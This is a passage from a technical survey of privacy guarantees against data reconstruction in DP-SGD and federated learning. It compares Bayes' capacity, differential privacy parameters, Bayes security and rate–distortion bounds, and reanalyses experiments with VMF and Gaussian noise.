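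They treat each round of local training as one use of a noisy channel that transmits at most κ nats, so n rounds transmit at most nκ nats. They prefer mutual information to quantitative information flow because the latter requires a known relationship between data and update, which a neural network doesn't provide. They also argue that a reconstruction attack involves the whole data distribution, not just a guess at the single most likely secret. The first objection does not hold for DP-SGD, since Bayes' capacity can be calculated from the noise and the clipping limit alone.

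In the experiments, κ ranged from 50 to 300 nats and training lasted 10,000 rounds. For colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, d is 3,072. A single round at κ = 50 lowers the bound by only 3%. At the same κ, 10,000 rounds give an nκ of 500,000 nats, and the bound falls by a factor of about e³²⁵. So the theorem gives a useful bound for one round but cannot explain the protection that Tan and colleagues observed after thousands of rounds.

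Their preferred defence adds noise to the training data before computing gradients. Because the update depends on the record only through its noisy copy, it can't carry more information about the record than that copy does. If the client draws the noise once and reuses the noisy data, the same argument limits the leakage of the entire run to κ, a far stronger bound than nκ. The defence also adds little training time, with an increase of 5% for a large image network compared with 485% for DP-SGD. With a small network, the average error of a gradient inversion attack rose from 0.14 without a defence to 0.33 at κ = 300 and 0.72 at κ = 50.

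Tan and colleagues also analyse DP-SGD and conclude that larger batches make it easier to attack. They limit the leakage of one step to L/σ² nats. Their proof drops a factor of one half, and restoring it gives L/(2σ²), which is 42 nats for L = 128 and σ = 1.23. However, this limit covers the whole batch, which has L times as many entries as one record. If the records are independent, the batch also has L times the entropy of one record, so L cancels from the bound on the error.

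Their experiment is also inconclusive. The attack reconstructed one image from each gradient, and they compared it with the average image of the local dataset. A larger batch naturally gives a better estimate of that average, but that estimate reveals little about any single record.

### Information about one record

Bourne and Allison address the main weaknesses of these bounds. Their informed attacker also sees every noisy update, knows the distribution the records come from, and may use any method of reconstruction. They measure leakage as the information the updates carry about the target once the attacker knows everything else:

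γ = I(target; all updates | other records).

The leakage of a run is at most the sum over its steps. With q the chance that the target enters a batch, each step contributes at most the KL divergence from N(0, σ²) to

(1 − q) N(0, σ²) + q N(1, σ²),

where N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. These are the same two distributions, without and with the target, that Hayes and colleagues compare at each step. Only q and σ appear, so a data holder can calculate the limit before training, without choosing a network or a clipping norm.

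For q = 1, the divergence is the 1/(2σ²) nats given earlier, or 0.72/σ² bits. In one of their runs, with σ = 0.816 and q = 0.0227, a step contributes about 0.0012 bits when the attacker doesn't know whether the target was in the batch. If the attacker knew that it was, the same step could leak 1.08 bits, more than 900 times as much.

### From leaked bits to unavoidable error

Rate–distortion theory gives the smallest average error that a description with a limited number of bits can achieve. The reconstruction ratio is the attacker's error divided by the error of the best blind guess. For k independent normal numbers with equal variance, an attacker with γ bits of information about them cannot get this ratio below 2^(−γ/k).

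One step at σ = 1 leaks at most 0.72 bits about a record the attacker knows was used. If the record is a single normal number, the ratio of the attacker's root-mean-square error to the prior standard deviation is at least 0.61. If the record is 16 independent normal numbers with equal variance, the 0.72-bit limit applies to all of them together, so the ratio is at least 0.97.

Images are not independent normal numbers, because neighbouring pixels are alike and most arrangements of pixels never occur. The general bound for m numbers therefore includes their entropy:

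total squared error ≥ (m / 2πe) · 2^(2(h − γ)/m) − ms².

The s² is the variance of normal noise that Bourne and Allison add to the image in their analysis. They add it because digital images take a finite number of values and so have a differential entropy of minus infinity. They calculate the entropy h of the noisy image, then subtract the noise's exact contribution to the error. Nobody adds this noise to the training data, and the attacker never sees it.

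Calculating h for a whole image would require an unrealistic amount of data. The method therefore rotates the image's coordinates and splits them into blocks of at most 32 numbers. The rotation mixes the coordinates so that all blocks have equal variance and their values look more like normally distributed noise. It also preserves squared error, so averaging the bounds for the blocks gives a valid bound for the whole image.

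The drawback is that the calculation applies the full γ to every block, as if the attacker could use all the leaked bits on each one. A colour photograph of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, or 384 blocks of 32, so the calculation can count the same bits 384 times. Smaller blocks usually have more entropy per number but increase this repeated counting. Bourne and Allison try several sizes and keep the best result.

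### Estimating entropy from a sample

They estimate each block's entropy by placing a small normal distribution around every image in a sample and calculating the entropy of the mixture. On average this estimate is too low, which makes the bound weaker but keeps it valid. They then subtract margins for errors from random sampling and numerical integration. The resulting bound holds with 95% confidence for all block sizes and noise levels they try, so picking the best one afterwards does not invalidate it.

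This confidence statement partly answers the objection that nobody knows the attacker's prior. The data holder still assumes that the records are independent draws from one distribution, but does not need to choose a number for the attacker's prior success.

With n images, the estimated entropy can exceed that of the added noise by at most log₂ n bits, so the bound must be zero once γ reaches log₂ n. For the 44,000 faces in the main experiment, the bound reaches zero at γ = 15.4 bits. A useful bound at a leakage of 33 bits would require at least ten billion images.

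### Pixel error and perceived similarity

Shifting a photograph slightly changes many pixels but leaves the face recognisable. The bound can therefore use other measures of a record in place of raw pixels. Bourne and Allison choose Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which compares features that a trained image network extracts from the images. The leakage stays the same, and only the entropy and the error of the blind guess must be recalculated.

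In their main experiment, they trained a network to classify faces as male or female using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Every row covers a full training run of 4,400 steps.

| ε | Leakage (bits) | Pixel ratio, at least | LPIPS ratio, at least | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.888 | 0.944 | 92.3% |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.805 | 0.892 | 95.4% |
| 8 | 1.81 | 0.696 | 0.801 | 95.7% |
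| 16 | 5.11 | 0.513 | 0.588 | 96.1% |
| 32 | 13.3 | 0.131 | 0.174 | 96.7% |
| 64 | 33.2 | 0 | 0 | 96.3% |

Without privacy protection, the network reached 97.1% accuracy. At ε = 16, a data holder loses one percentage point of accuracy but can show that every attacker's average pixel error is at least 51% of the blind guess's. At ε = 8, the pixel ratio was between 0.68 and 0.75 on all four image collections tested. Accuracy varied much more, from 97.0% on handwritten digits to 60.3% on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs.

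By the same measure, one step at σ = 1 can leak 0.72 bits if the attacker knows that the target took part. This is more than the limit for the whole run at ε = 4.

It is harder to judge whether a ratio of 0.51 protects anyone. In Bourne and Allison's reconstructions of six handwritten digits, most were wrong at an average ratio of 0.85, but all six were right at 0.65. An attacker can therefore recover what matters about a simple image even when the ratio is well above zero. For faces, the LPIPS ratio is probably more relevant than the pixel ratio, though it does not directly measure whether someone would recognise the person.

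### Attacks on one step and on 100

To test the bound, Bourne and Allison attacked a model whose gradient is the image itself, so the network removes no information about the image. They adapted the prior-aware attack of Hayes and colleagues. The attacker has 44,000 other faces and submits their average, weighted by how well each face explains the noisy updates. This average minimizes the expected squared error if the other faces represent the prior.

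They attacked 100 faces under two conditions with the same leakage limit. The attacker saw either a single step that certainly included the target, or 100 steps that each included it with probability 0.02. The first column gives the σ of the single step.

| σ | Leakage (bits) | Lower bound on pixel ratio | Attack on one step | Attack on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.789 | 0.920 | 0.970 |
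| 0.5 | 2.89 | 0.628 | 0.884 | 0.941 |
| 0.3 | 8.01 | 0.373 | 0.768 | 0.840 |
| 0.1 | 72.1 | 0 | 0.707 | 0.725 |

The average error stayed above the bound in every case. The attack on 100 steps did worse because the attacker had to work out which steps included the target. LPIPS ratios were higher, at 0.98 for one step at σ = 1 and 0.91 at σ = 0.3.

The last row understates the danger because this attack averages other people's faces, which limits how closely it can match a new face. It levels off at about 0.71, however little noise there is. An attacker who searched freely for an image, or who had a shortlist of images that included the target, could do better at σ = 0.1, and the bound does not rule out a perfect reconstruction at that noise level.

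### Where the bound is loose

The difference between the bound and the attack results could come from a loose bound, a weak attack, or something about DP-SGD itself. Bourne and Allison separate these causes by building a release that makes the best use of its bits. It publishes only which image in a fixed codebook of typical images is closest to the target, so with 256 images it leaks at most 8 bits.

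For CelebA pixels at 8 bits, the bound is 0.374. Counting only the information that the codebook release reveals about each block raises the bound to 0.641, while the best reconstruction from the codebook has a ratio of 0.651. Almost all of the gap between the original bound and the best reconstruction for this release therefore comes from counting the full leakage for every block, and almost none comes from the rate–distortion step.

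The attack on one DP-SGD step with the same leakage has a ratio of 0.768. Part of the remaining gap may come from a weak attack or an overestimate of the leakage. But the bits that DP-SGD leaks are also less useful to an attacker, because they are spread over a noisy gradient with thousands of coordinates, while the codebook uses all its bits to describe the image. A bound that depends only on the number of bits must also hold for the codebook.

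### Average error and particular people

The bound applies to the error averaged over the population and the noise, so it does not rule out a much more accurate reconstruction of one person's data. In the tests with at most 0.72 bits of leakage, between 9% and 40% of the targets had errors below the bound, depending on the dataset and the measure.

Average error can stay high even when some records are fully exposed. Suppose a release reveals one record in a hundred perfectly and nothing about the rest. The average squared error falls by only 1%, giving a reconstruction ratio of 0.995, so the ratio alone would not distinguish this release from a safe one. DP-SGD with ordinary noise can't expose any record this completely, because clipping limits each record's influence.

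The assumption of independent records also excludes some common practices. If a data holder subtracts the average of the training set from every image, each processed record depends on all the others, and the proof no longer applies. Using an average from separate public data avoids this. Each additional training run on the same records, for example to choose the learning rate, adds leakage if the attacker can see it. Bourne and Allison leave such runs out of their reported figures, as does most work on DP-SGD.

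The bound also does not cover an attacker with outside information about the target, such as an older photograph of the same person. That attacker starts with a smaller error than they would get by guessing the average face, and the entropy of the whole population is larger than their remaining uncertainty about the target.

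## What epsilon and delta imply about Bayes' capacity

When δ = 0, a small ε guarantees a small Bayes' capacity, but the converse doesn't hold. When δ > 0, the capacity can be very large even if ε = 0. A data holder who has calculated one measure therefore can't simply convert it into the other.

### Pure differential privacy and one record

Suppose an informed attacker is trying to identify a record with v possible values, so the channel has v rows. If neighbours are datasets that differ by swapping one record, any two rows correspond to neighbouring datasets. With δ = 0, no entry in a column can be more than e^ε times another entry in that column.

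Now fix any one row. The largest entry in each column is at most e^ε times the fixed row's entry, and the fixed row sums to 1. Adding up the columns gives

Bayes' capacity ≤ e^ε.

The capacity is still at most e^ε if ε refers to adding or removing a record, because the fixed row is then the one for the dataset without the target. This holds even though the probability of an output may differ by a factor of up to e^(2ε) between two values of the target, as Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2010) show in *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow*.

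Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, prove a sharper limit for swapped records:

Bayes' capacity ≤ v·e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε).

They rearrange the channel into a symmetric matrix, but there is a shorter proof. If the largest entry in a column is m, the other v − 1 entries are each at least m·e^(−ε), so the column adds up to at least m(1 + (v − 1)e^(−ε)). The columns add up to v in total, because each of the v rows sums to 1. Since the capacity is the sum of the largest entries in each column, it is at most v / (1 + (v − 1)e^(−ε)).

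In the example with records A, B and C, ε is about 2.3. The simple limit on Bayes' capacity is about 10 and the sharper limit is 2.5, while the actual capacity is 1.76.

Randomised response reaches the sharper limit. Under it, a person reports the true value with probability e^ε/(v − 1 + e^ε) and each of the other v − 1 values with probability 1/(v − 1 + e^ε). Gonze and colleagues give an example with three values and ε = log 2, in which the person reports the true value half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The capacity is 1.5, below e^ε = 2.

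Under pure differential privacy, dividing the sharper limit by v gives the attacker's highest possible chance of success when all values are equally likely. The result is the same as Swanberg and colleagues' formula with b = 1/v.

### Several unknown records

If u records are unknown, two possible datasets can differ in as many as u places. Entries for datasets that differ in d places can differ by a factor of up to e^(dε). For any dataset, there are (u choose d)·(v − 1)^d others that differ from it in exactly d places. Repeating the column argument with these counts gives

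Bayes' capacity ≤ [v·e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε)]^u.

Alvim and colleagues proved this in 2011 and constructed a channel that reaches the limit. The channel amounts to applying randomised response to each record separately. Barthe and Köpf had independently found the same expression and shown that no lower limit is valid.

The exponent u makes the limit grow rapidly with batch size. With ε = 1 and 1,000 possible values for each image, the limit is 2.71 for one image and about 3 × 10⁵⁵ for a batch of 128. Even so, an attacker's chance of guessing the whole batch correctly rises only from 10⁻³⁸⁴ to at most 3 × 10⁻³²⁹, and the chance of guessing a given image rises from 0.1% to at most 0.27%.

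### A capacity near 1 with unlimited ε

A small Bayes' capacity does not imply a small ε. In 2010, Alvim and colleagues described a channel that releases the true value with a very small probability and otherwise releases one of the other values at random. With 1,000 possible records and a one-in-a-billion chance of releasing the true one, the channel is about a million times as likely to release any given wrong record as the true one, so ε is about 13.8. If the channel never releases the true record, ε is infinite.

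The capacity is 1.001 in both cases. An attacker learns only that the released record is almost certainly, or certainly, not the target, which leaves 999 candidates instead of 1,000.

Alvim and colleagues also show that mutual information can be close to zero while ε is unlimited, but here the reason is that the only secret with a distinctive row is very unlikely. Capacity does not have this problem because it doesn't depend on how likely each secret is.

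A low capacity does guarantee a small δ. The total variation distance between two rows is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs. Adding up the larger of the two rows' entries in each column gives 1 plus this distance. This sum can't exceed the capacity, so a channel with capacity K satisfies the (ε, δ) condition with ε = 0 and δ = K − 1. In the example, δ is only 0.001, so the rows are very similar overall even though the ratio between individual entries is unlimited.

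### What δ changes

A mechanism that publishes the secret with probability δ = 10⁻⁵ and otherwise publishes nothing is (0, δ)-differentially private, because any two secrets give the same output except with probability δ. With 10¹² possible secrets, its column maxima are 1 − δ for publishing nothing and δ for each secret, so its capacity is about 10⁷.

This follows from a general limit. Fix one row again. In each column, the largest entry is at most e^ε times the fixed row's entry, plus any excess above that amount. The (ε, δ) condition limits each other row's total excess to δ, so

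Bayes' capacity ≤ e^ε + (v − 1)δ.

The mechanism reaches this limit with ε = 0. The limit grows in proportion to the number of values the secret can take when δ is positive, whereas with δ = 0 the capacity is at most e^ε regardless of that number.

The factor of 10⁷ raises the attacker's chance of success from 10⁻¹² to only 10⁻⁵, or about one in 100,000. That may be an acceptable risk for one person, but if a million people use the mechanism, it will publish about ten of their secrets in full.

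DP-SGD also shows that ε and δ together don't determine the capacity. At σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, one step has ε ≈ 4.38 for adding or removing a record, regardless of the number of parameters. But the capacity for a full ball of possible gradients rises from 1.80 with one parameter to 5 × 10⁵⁰ with 13,700. For a fixed list of v candidates, the trade-off curve f does give an upper bound on the capacity, v·(1 − f(1/v)), which is 18 for 1,000 candidates and σ = 1.

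### A capacity of 1.80 with ε = 10

For a model with one parameter, a bound based on ε alone can be far larger than the capacity. When the clipped gradient can be any number from −1 to 1 and σ = 1, the capacity is 1.80. Replacing the record can move the gradient by 2, so ε is about 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Ignoring δ and using e^ε as an upper bound on the capacity would give about 22,000.

The two numbers differ so much because rare outputs affect ε much more than they affect the capacity. For a released value y, the likelihood ratio between gradients of 1 and −1 is e^(2y). It reaches e¹⁰ only when y is at least 5, which happens about three times in 100,000 even if the gradient is 1. Such outputs add almost nothing to the capacity, which is a total over all outputs, but at a δ of 10⁻⁵ they are common enough to determine ε.

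A different (ε, δ) pair from the same step can give a close limit on the capacity. For records A, B and C, whose clipped gradients are −1, 0 and 1, take B as the fixed row. The rows for A and C each have a total variation distance of 0.383 from B's row. With ε = 0, the general limit is 1 + 2 × 0.383 = 1.77, which equals the capacity before the output is rounded to low, middle or high. But if the gradient can be any number in the interval, v is infinite and this limit is useless.

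### Average and worst outputs

Gonze and colleagues also express pure ε as a capacity. They consider an attacker who cares about the best result any one observation could give, not the average over all observations. The largest factor by which this attacker's gain can grow, over all priors and non-negative gain functions, is e^ε. Bayes' capacity is the corresponding factor for an attacker who cares about the average.

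*Unifying Privacy Measures via Maximal (α, β)-Leakage (MαbeL)* (Gilani, Kurri and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of measures that connects Bayes' capacity to the ε of pure differential privacy. Each measure takes the attacker's chance of a correct guess given each output, raises it to a power t, averages over the outputs, and takes the t-th root. It then compares the result with the chance of a correct guess before the release, in the worst case over priors and over what the attacker wants to guess. At t = 1, the measure is maximal leakage, which is the logarithm of Bayes' capacity. As t increases, the outputs that help the attacker most count for more, and in the limit the measure equals ε.

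The two ends of this series can rank the same mechanisms in opposite orders. With 1,000 possible records, the earlier mechanism that always releases a wrong record has a capacity of 1.001, while randomised response at ε = 1 has a capacity of 2.71. The first mechanism is therefore safer by capacity, but it is less safe by ε because its ε is infinite.

### Pairs of secrets are not enough

Besides rare outputs, such disagreements can arise because differential privacy compares secrets two at a time. Two mechanisms can match on every pair but have different capacities.

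Suppose there are three equally likely records. Mechanism 1 names the true record 30% of the time and otherwise releases nothing. Mechanism 2 never names the true record. It rules out one wrong record 30% of the time, the other 30% of the time, and releases nothing the remaining 40%.

When the secret is narrowed to any two of the three records, each mechanism has a 30% chance of producing an output that reveals which one it is. Every other output is equally likely for both records. The mechanisms therefore have the same trade-off curve for every pair and the same (ε, δ) guarantees, but their Bayes' capacities are 1.6 and 1.3.

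| Attacker's goal | Before the release | Mechanism 1 | Mechanism 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the secret record | 33% | 53% | 43% |
| Name a record that isn't the secret | 67% | 77% | 87% |

Mechanism 1 has the higher capacity and is more useful to an attacker who wants to identify the record. Mechanism 2 is more useful to an attacker who wants to rule out a candidate. Neither mechanism is safer against both attackers, and a reader could not tell this from one measure alone.

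### What refinement adds

Comparing mechanisms by refinement doesn't require choosing an attacker. If mechanism N refines mechanism M, meaning N is equivalent to M followed by further processing, then N's capacity and ε are both no higher than M's, so the two measures can't rank the pair in opposite orders.

When there are only two secrets, N refines M exactly when N's trade-off curve is nowhere below M's, an earlier result by Fernandes and colleagues that Gonze and colleagues use. For DP-SGD, comparing the curves can show which of two mechanisms better hides whether a known record was present. It can't show which one better hides the record's content among many candidates, as the three-record example demonstrates.

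Gonze and colleagues apply this test to local differential privacy, in which people randomise their own data before sending it. Several widely used protocols represent a person's value as a row of bits with a single 1 and randomise each bit separately. A "symmetric" version keeps each bit with probability e^(ε/2)/(e^(ε/2) + 1). An "optimised" version sends a 1 with probability 1/2 when the true bit is 1, and with probability 1/(e^ε + 1) when the true bit is 0.

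Suppose ε = 2 and someone wants to detect a 1. At a false-alarm rate of 12%, the lowest possible miss rate is 50% for the optimised version and 68% for the symmetric one, so the optimised version leaks more. At a false-alarm rate of 27%, the symmetric version leaks more, with a lowest miss rate of 27% compared with 42% for the optimised one. The curves of miss rate against false-alarm rate cross, so neither single-bit mechanism refines the other, although the two full protocols have the same ε.

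A third protocol adds Laplace noise to each bit and reports a 1 if the result exceeds a threshold. At the same ε, it refines the symmetric protocol for every threshold between 0.5 and 1, so a data holder can call it safer without specifying what attackers want. How it compares with the optimised protocol depends on the settings. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, its single-bit mechanism refines the optimised one only when ε is at most about 0.8. Gonze and colleagues prove that refinement between single-bit mechanisms always carries over to the full protocols, but a lack of refinement between single-bit mechanisms does not rule out refinement between the full protocols.

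### Bayes security

*Bayes Security* proposes another measure that needs no prior. It takes the attacker's chance of being wrong after the observation, divided by the chance before it. Bayes security, written β*, is the lowest value of this ratio over all priors. A value of 1 means the observation never helps the attacker, and 0 means that for some prior it removes all doubt.

The worst prior for this measure divides the probability equally between the two secrets that are easiest to tell apart, so β* is 1 minus the largest total variation distance between any two rows. Bayes security is therefore equivalent to a special case of approximate differential privacy. A mechanism with Bayes security β* satisfies the (ε, δ) condition for those secrets with ε = 0, and the smallest δ for which it does so is 1 − β*.

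Pure differential privacy guarantees that β* is at least 2/(1 + e^ε). A lower bound on β* does not generally limit ε, because a single output that is possible under one secret and impossible under another makes ε infinite, however rare that output is.

For one DP-SGD step that certainly includes the target, the largest distance between two rows is 2Φ(1/σ) − 1. β* is one minus this distance, so at σ = 1 it is 0.32, regardless of the number of parameters. An attacker whose prior probability of success is b succeeds with probability at most 1 − β*(1 − b).

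The prior determines whether this limit or the capacity limit is tighter. For the single clipped number at σ = 1, an attacker with two equally likely candidates succeeds at most 84% of the time according to Bayes security and 90% according to capacity. With 1,000 equally likely candidates, the limits are 68% and 0.18%. *Bayes Security* reports a similar pattern in simulations, where capacity generally gave tighter limits for priors spread over many secrets and Bayes security gave tighter limits for priors concentrated on a few.

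A high β* can be misleading when the list of candidates is long. *Bayes Security* gives the example of randomised response with a million possible values and ε = 10. β* is then 0.978, so an attacker choosing between two equally likely values is right only 51.1% of the time, which the paper treats as reassuring despite the large ε. But the capacity is about 21,600, so if all million values are equally likely, the attacker's chance of naming the right one rises from one in a million to 2.2%.

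Bayes security also has no equivalent of the miracle theorem. Its limit on the chance of a wrong guess does not generally hold for other ways of scoring errors, even when every score lies between 0 and 1.

### A closed formula for DP-SGD

In *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference*, Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024) calculate Bayes security for a whole training run. Their informed attacker sees every update and must work out which of several candidate records the training data included.

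1. The worst prior involves only two secrets, so they compare the two candidates that are easiest to tell apart.
2. They give the attacker the target's noisy gradient at each step, without the other records' contributions. This can only help the attacker.
3. The target enters each batch with probability q, so over T steps there are 2^T possible patterns of participation. Each pattern gives a different normal distribution, and the attacker sees a mixture of them.
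4. They replace the mixture with a single normal distribution, as if the target took part in every step with its gradient multiplied by q.

Written with the normal distribution function Φ, the result is

β* ≈ 2Φ(−q√T/σ).

If a data holder wants to limit an attacker choosing between two equally likely candidates to a 51% success rate over 5,000 steps, the formula gives q ≈ 0.00035σ. The calculation is orders of magnitude faster than the numerical methods data holders normally use.

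Replacing the mixture introduces an error, which we can compute exactly for one randomly sampled step because the total variation distance is q times its value when the target is certain to take part. At σ = 1 and small q, the true distance is 0.68q and the formula gives 0.80q. At σ = 0.5, the true distance is 0.95q and the formula gives 1.60q. Cherubin and colleagues also advise against using the formula when σ is below 1.

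For longer runs at q = 0.001 and σ of at least 1, the formula's β* differed from that of a precise numerical method by at most 0.01 after 50,000 steps and by about 0.02 after 100,000. The theorem's error bound is proportional to √(qT)/σ, with an unspecified constant. That term is about 7 after 50,000 steps at σ = 1, although β* can't exceed 1. The evidence that the formula is accurate in long runs therefore comes from the numerical comparison, not the proof.

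Bayes security also limits how often an attacker detects a record at a chosen false-alarm rate, but less tightly than the full trade-off curve does. In one example, the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 10% is at most 12.8% according to Bayes security and 11.3% according to the curve. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the limits are 3.8% and 1.2%.

Cherubin and colleagues get stronger guarantees for an attacker who knows everything about a record except one attribute. At each step, they try every possible value of the attribute for each record in the batch and measure how far the clipped gradient moves. For example, if changing the attribute moves the gradient by at most 0.2c, one step at σ = 1 has a total variation distance of at most 8%, compared with 68% for two arbitrary records. This takes extra computation during training, and the resulting number depends on the private data. They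 also show that the guarantee for arbitrary records can't be improved for this attacker without some information about the gradients, because changing one attribute could reverse a gradient.

### Leakage from one noisy observation

Pointwise maximal leakage, which measures the leakage from a single observation y, is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing y can raise an attacker's expected gain, for a given prior and any non-negative gain function. For noisy numbers, this factor is

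max_x f(y | x) / f(y),

where f(y) is the density of y averaged over the prior. If the prior gives every secret some probability, the average of this factor over all observations is the Bayes' capacity.

*On the Information Leakage Envelope of the Gaussian Mechanism* (Saeidian, 2026) studies this factor for a secret number with added Gaussian noise. If the secret can be any real number, the factor has no upper limit, so Saeidian looks for a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. This δ is the maximum chance that the limit fails and differs from the δ of differential privacy.

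Such a limit must still hold if the attacker processes the observation. Suppose the secret and the noise are both normal with the same variance, and δ = 10⁻⁵. For the raw observation, the factor stays below about 24,400 with the required probability. But the attacker could record only whether the observation fell in the extreme upper or lower tail, each with probability δ/2, or in neither. Some possible secrets are large enough to make an observation in the upper tail almost certain, so learning that it fell there can raise the attacker's gain by a factor of 2/δ, or 200,000.

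Saeidian proves that if the secret is normal and its variance is at most three times that of the noise, no deterministic processing can do worse than 2/δ for any δ below one half. A similar result holds for some other unbounded secrets when δ is small enough. Adding more noise than the variance condition requires does not lower the limit, because a large enough secret can still make an output in the tail almost certain.

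Clipping rules out such secrets in DP-SGD, and Saeidian leaves bounded secrets for future work. But when the attacker has v equally likely candidates, an observation can raise a candidate's probability from 1/v to at most 1, so the factor never exceeds v.

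## Whether equal epsilon means equal reconstruction risk

Two sets of experiments found that DP-SGD settings with the same ε and δ don't protect equally well against reconstruction. Biswas and colleagues compared Gaussian noise with VMF noise, which changes only the gradient's direction. Hayes and colleagues used only Gaussian noise and varied the sampling rate and noise level together. A full trade-off curve explains most of the second result but not the first.

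### Converting VMF noise to ε and δ

Biswas and colleagues trained their network of 13,700 parameters to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Each dataset has 60,000 training images in ten classes. They cropped the digits and shrank the clothing pictures to 16 × 16 pixels, which kept the network small enough to treat its gradient as a single vector. They trained for three passes through the data in batches of 128.

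VMF noise has its own guarantee, metric privacy, which lets the likelihood ratio between two gradients grow with the angle between them. The metric privacy parameter can be in the hundreds and isn't comparable with an ordinary ε, so Biswas and colleagues converted the guarantees for both kinds of noise to a common ε using Rényi divergence, the quantity that Rényi differential privacy limits.

1. Find the two gradients that are easiest to tell apart. For VMF noise these point in opposite directions, so the calculation assumes that one record can reverse the average gradient of the whole batch.
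2. Calculate the Rényi divergence of order t between the two resulting distributions. The exact formula uses Bessel functions, but when tκ is much smaller than p it comes to about 2tκ²/p. Gaussian noise gives t/(2σ²), so by this measure VMF noise is equivalent to Gaussian noise with σ = √p/(2κ).
3. Lower the result to account for random sampling, with q = 128/60,000, and add it up over the training steps.
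4. Convert the total to ε at δ = 1/60,000.

They also tried converting to ε and δ before accounting for sampling and repeated steps, and kept whichever order gave the smaller ε. For a given κ, VMF noise has the lowest divergence when the client applies it to the whole gradient at once instead of layer by layer.

### Reconstruction and accuracy at the same ε

Biswas and colleagues measured reconstruction by running Geiping and colleagues' Inverting Gradients attack, which searches for images whose gradient points in the same direction as the observed one. They ran it for 10,000 iterations on a batch of 128 images. A higher MSE or a lower SSIM means a worse reconstruction.

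| Protection | ε | MNIST MSE | MNIST SSIM | Fashion MSE | Fashion SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.370 | 0.235 | 0.407 | 0.230 |
| Clipping only | – | 2.637 | 0.258 | 1.734 | 0.156 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1.23 | 0.49 | 3.923 | 0.105 | 2.499 | 0.047 |
| VMF, κ = 75 | 0.49 | 4.396 | −0.004 | 2.946 | 0.002 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.174 | 173 | 2.822 | 0.244 | 1.833 | 0.138 |
| VMF, κ = 500 | 173 | 4.311 | 0.014 | 2.879 | 0.009 |

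VMF noise protected better than Gaussian noise at every ε tested, and VMF noise at ε = 173 protected better than Gaussian noise at ε = 0.49. As ε rose across this range, the MNIST error fell by 28% under Gaussian noise but by only 2% under VMF noise.

Gaussian noise, however, preserved more accuracy than VMF noise. At ε = 0.49, the network classified 86.56% of MNIST images correctly with Gaussian noise and 32.97% with VMF noise. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 74.89% and 44.95%. Without protection, the network reached 93.99% on MNIST and 84.71% on Fashion-MNIST. The gap between the two types of noise narrowed as ε rose, but accuracy remained higher with Gaussian noise throughout.

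Both results occur because VMF noise at these settings almost completely hides the gradient's direction. The released vector is typically 89.7 degrees from the true direction at κ = 75 and 87.9 degrees at κ = 500, where 90 degrees would mean no relation. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.174 adds a vector of length about 20 to the summed gradient. The sum of 128 clipped gradients can be as long as 128, and at that length the noise turns it by only 9 degrees. The noise turns a shorter sum further, but the update still carries far more information about direction than it does with VMF noise, both for training and for an attack that matches directions.

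The conversion treats these settings as equal because it is based on their worst cases, but the Gaussian worst case happens routinely, while the VMF worst case requires the other gradients in the batch to nearly cancel out. Suppose the clipped gradients in a batch add up to a vector of length 50c. Adding one more record can then turn the average by at most 1.1 degrees. At κ = 500, that turn moves the distribution of the released vector by about 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 8.5 for the reversal assumed in the conversion. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.174, any record whose gradient reaches the clipping norm moves the distribution by 5.7 standard deviations, the Gaussian worst case.

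VMF noise also discards the gradient's length, but this probably matters little here. The attack doesn't use length, and training uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients.

### Checking the settings

The tables of reconstruction results list σ = 0.0174 for the Gaussian setting at ε = 173, but the text gives 0.17 and the full list of settings gives 0.174. The correct value is almost certainly 0.174. A standard Rényi calculation gives ε = 173 for σ = 0.174, whereas σ = 0.0174 would give an ε in the thousands. The reconstruction errors also fit 0.174, since the MNIST error was 2.954 at σ = 0.229 and 2.891 at σ = 0.204, and continuing that trend to σ = 0.174 gives about 2.82, close to the reported 2.822.

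A second problem affects the ε values. Biswas and colleagues multiply the divergence for VMF noise by three, the number of passes through the data. But their sampling rate is for a single batch, and three passes with batches of 128 take about 1,400 steps. Repeating the calculation with three steps gives an ε of 0.48 at κ = 75 and 173 at κ = 500, consistent with the published values, but the published Gaussian values match a calculation with all 1,400 steps. Counting every step for VMF noise too would raise its ε to about 1.5 at κ = 75 and about 450 at κ = 500.

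The two mechanisms were therefore not at equal ε. Under the Gaussian accounting, the VMF setting that matches σ = 1.23 is κ ≈ 48 instead of 75, and the setting that matches σ = 0.174 is κ ≈ 336 instead of 500. A smaller κ means more noise, so correcting the mistake would make VMF noise look even more protective and even less accurate. The finding that equal ε doesn't mean equal reconstruction still holds, but the published pairs of settings shouldn't be used to convert between the two mechanisms.

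An appendix table appears to contradict the main results because it covers a different attack, Deep Leakage from Gradients (DLG), an older search that matches the whole gradient, including its length. Under DLG, Gaussian noise at σ = 0.174 (again printed as 0.0174) and VMF noise at κ = 500 give almost the same protection. The errors are 0.2931 for Gaussian noise and 0.2904 for VMF noise on MNIST, and 0.2331 and 0.2328 on Fashion-MNIST. Gaussian noise also has slightly lower SSIM on both datasets, so it protects slightly better on every measure.

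DLG reconstructs unprotected images better than the main attack does, with an SSIM of 0.45 on MNIST, but Biswas and colleagues found that it failed under even the lightest noise of either kind. They excluded it for this reason and because, they note, it works only for batches of up to eight. The exclusion is fair, since an attack that fails against both defences can't show which is stronger, but it leaves only one attack as evidence for the large gap between the two mechanisms.

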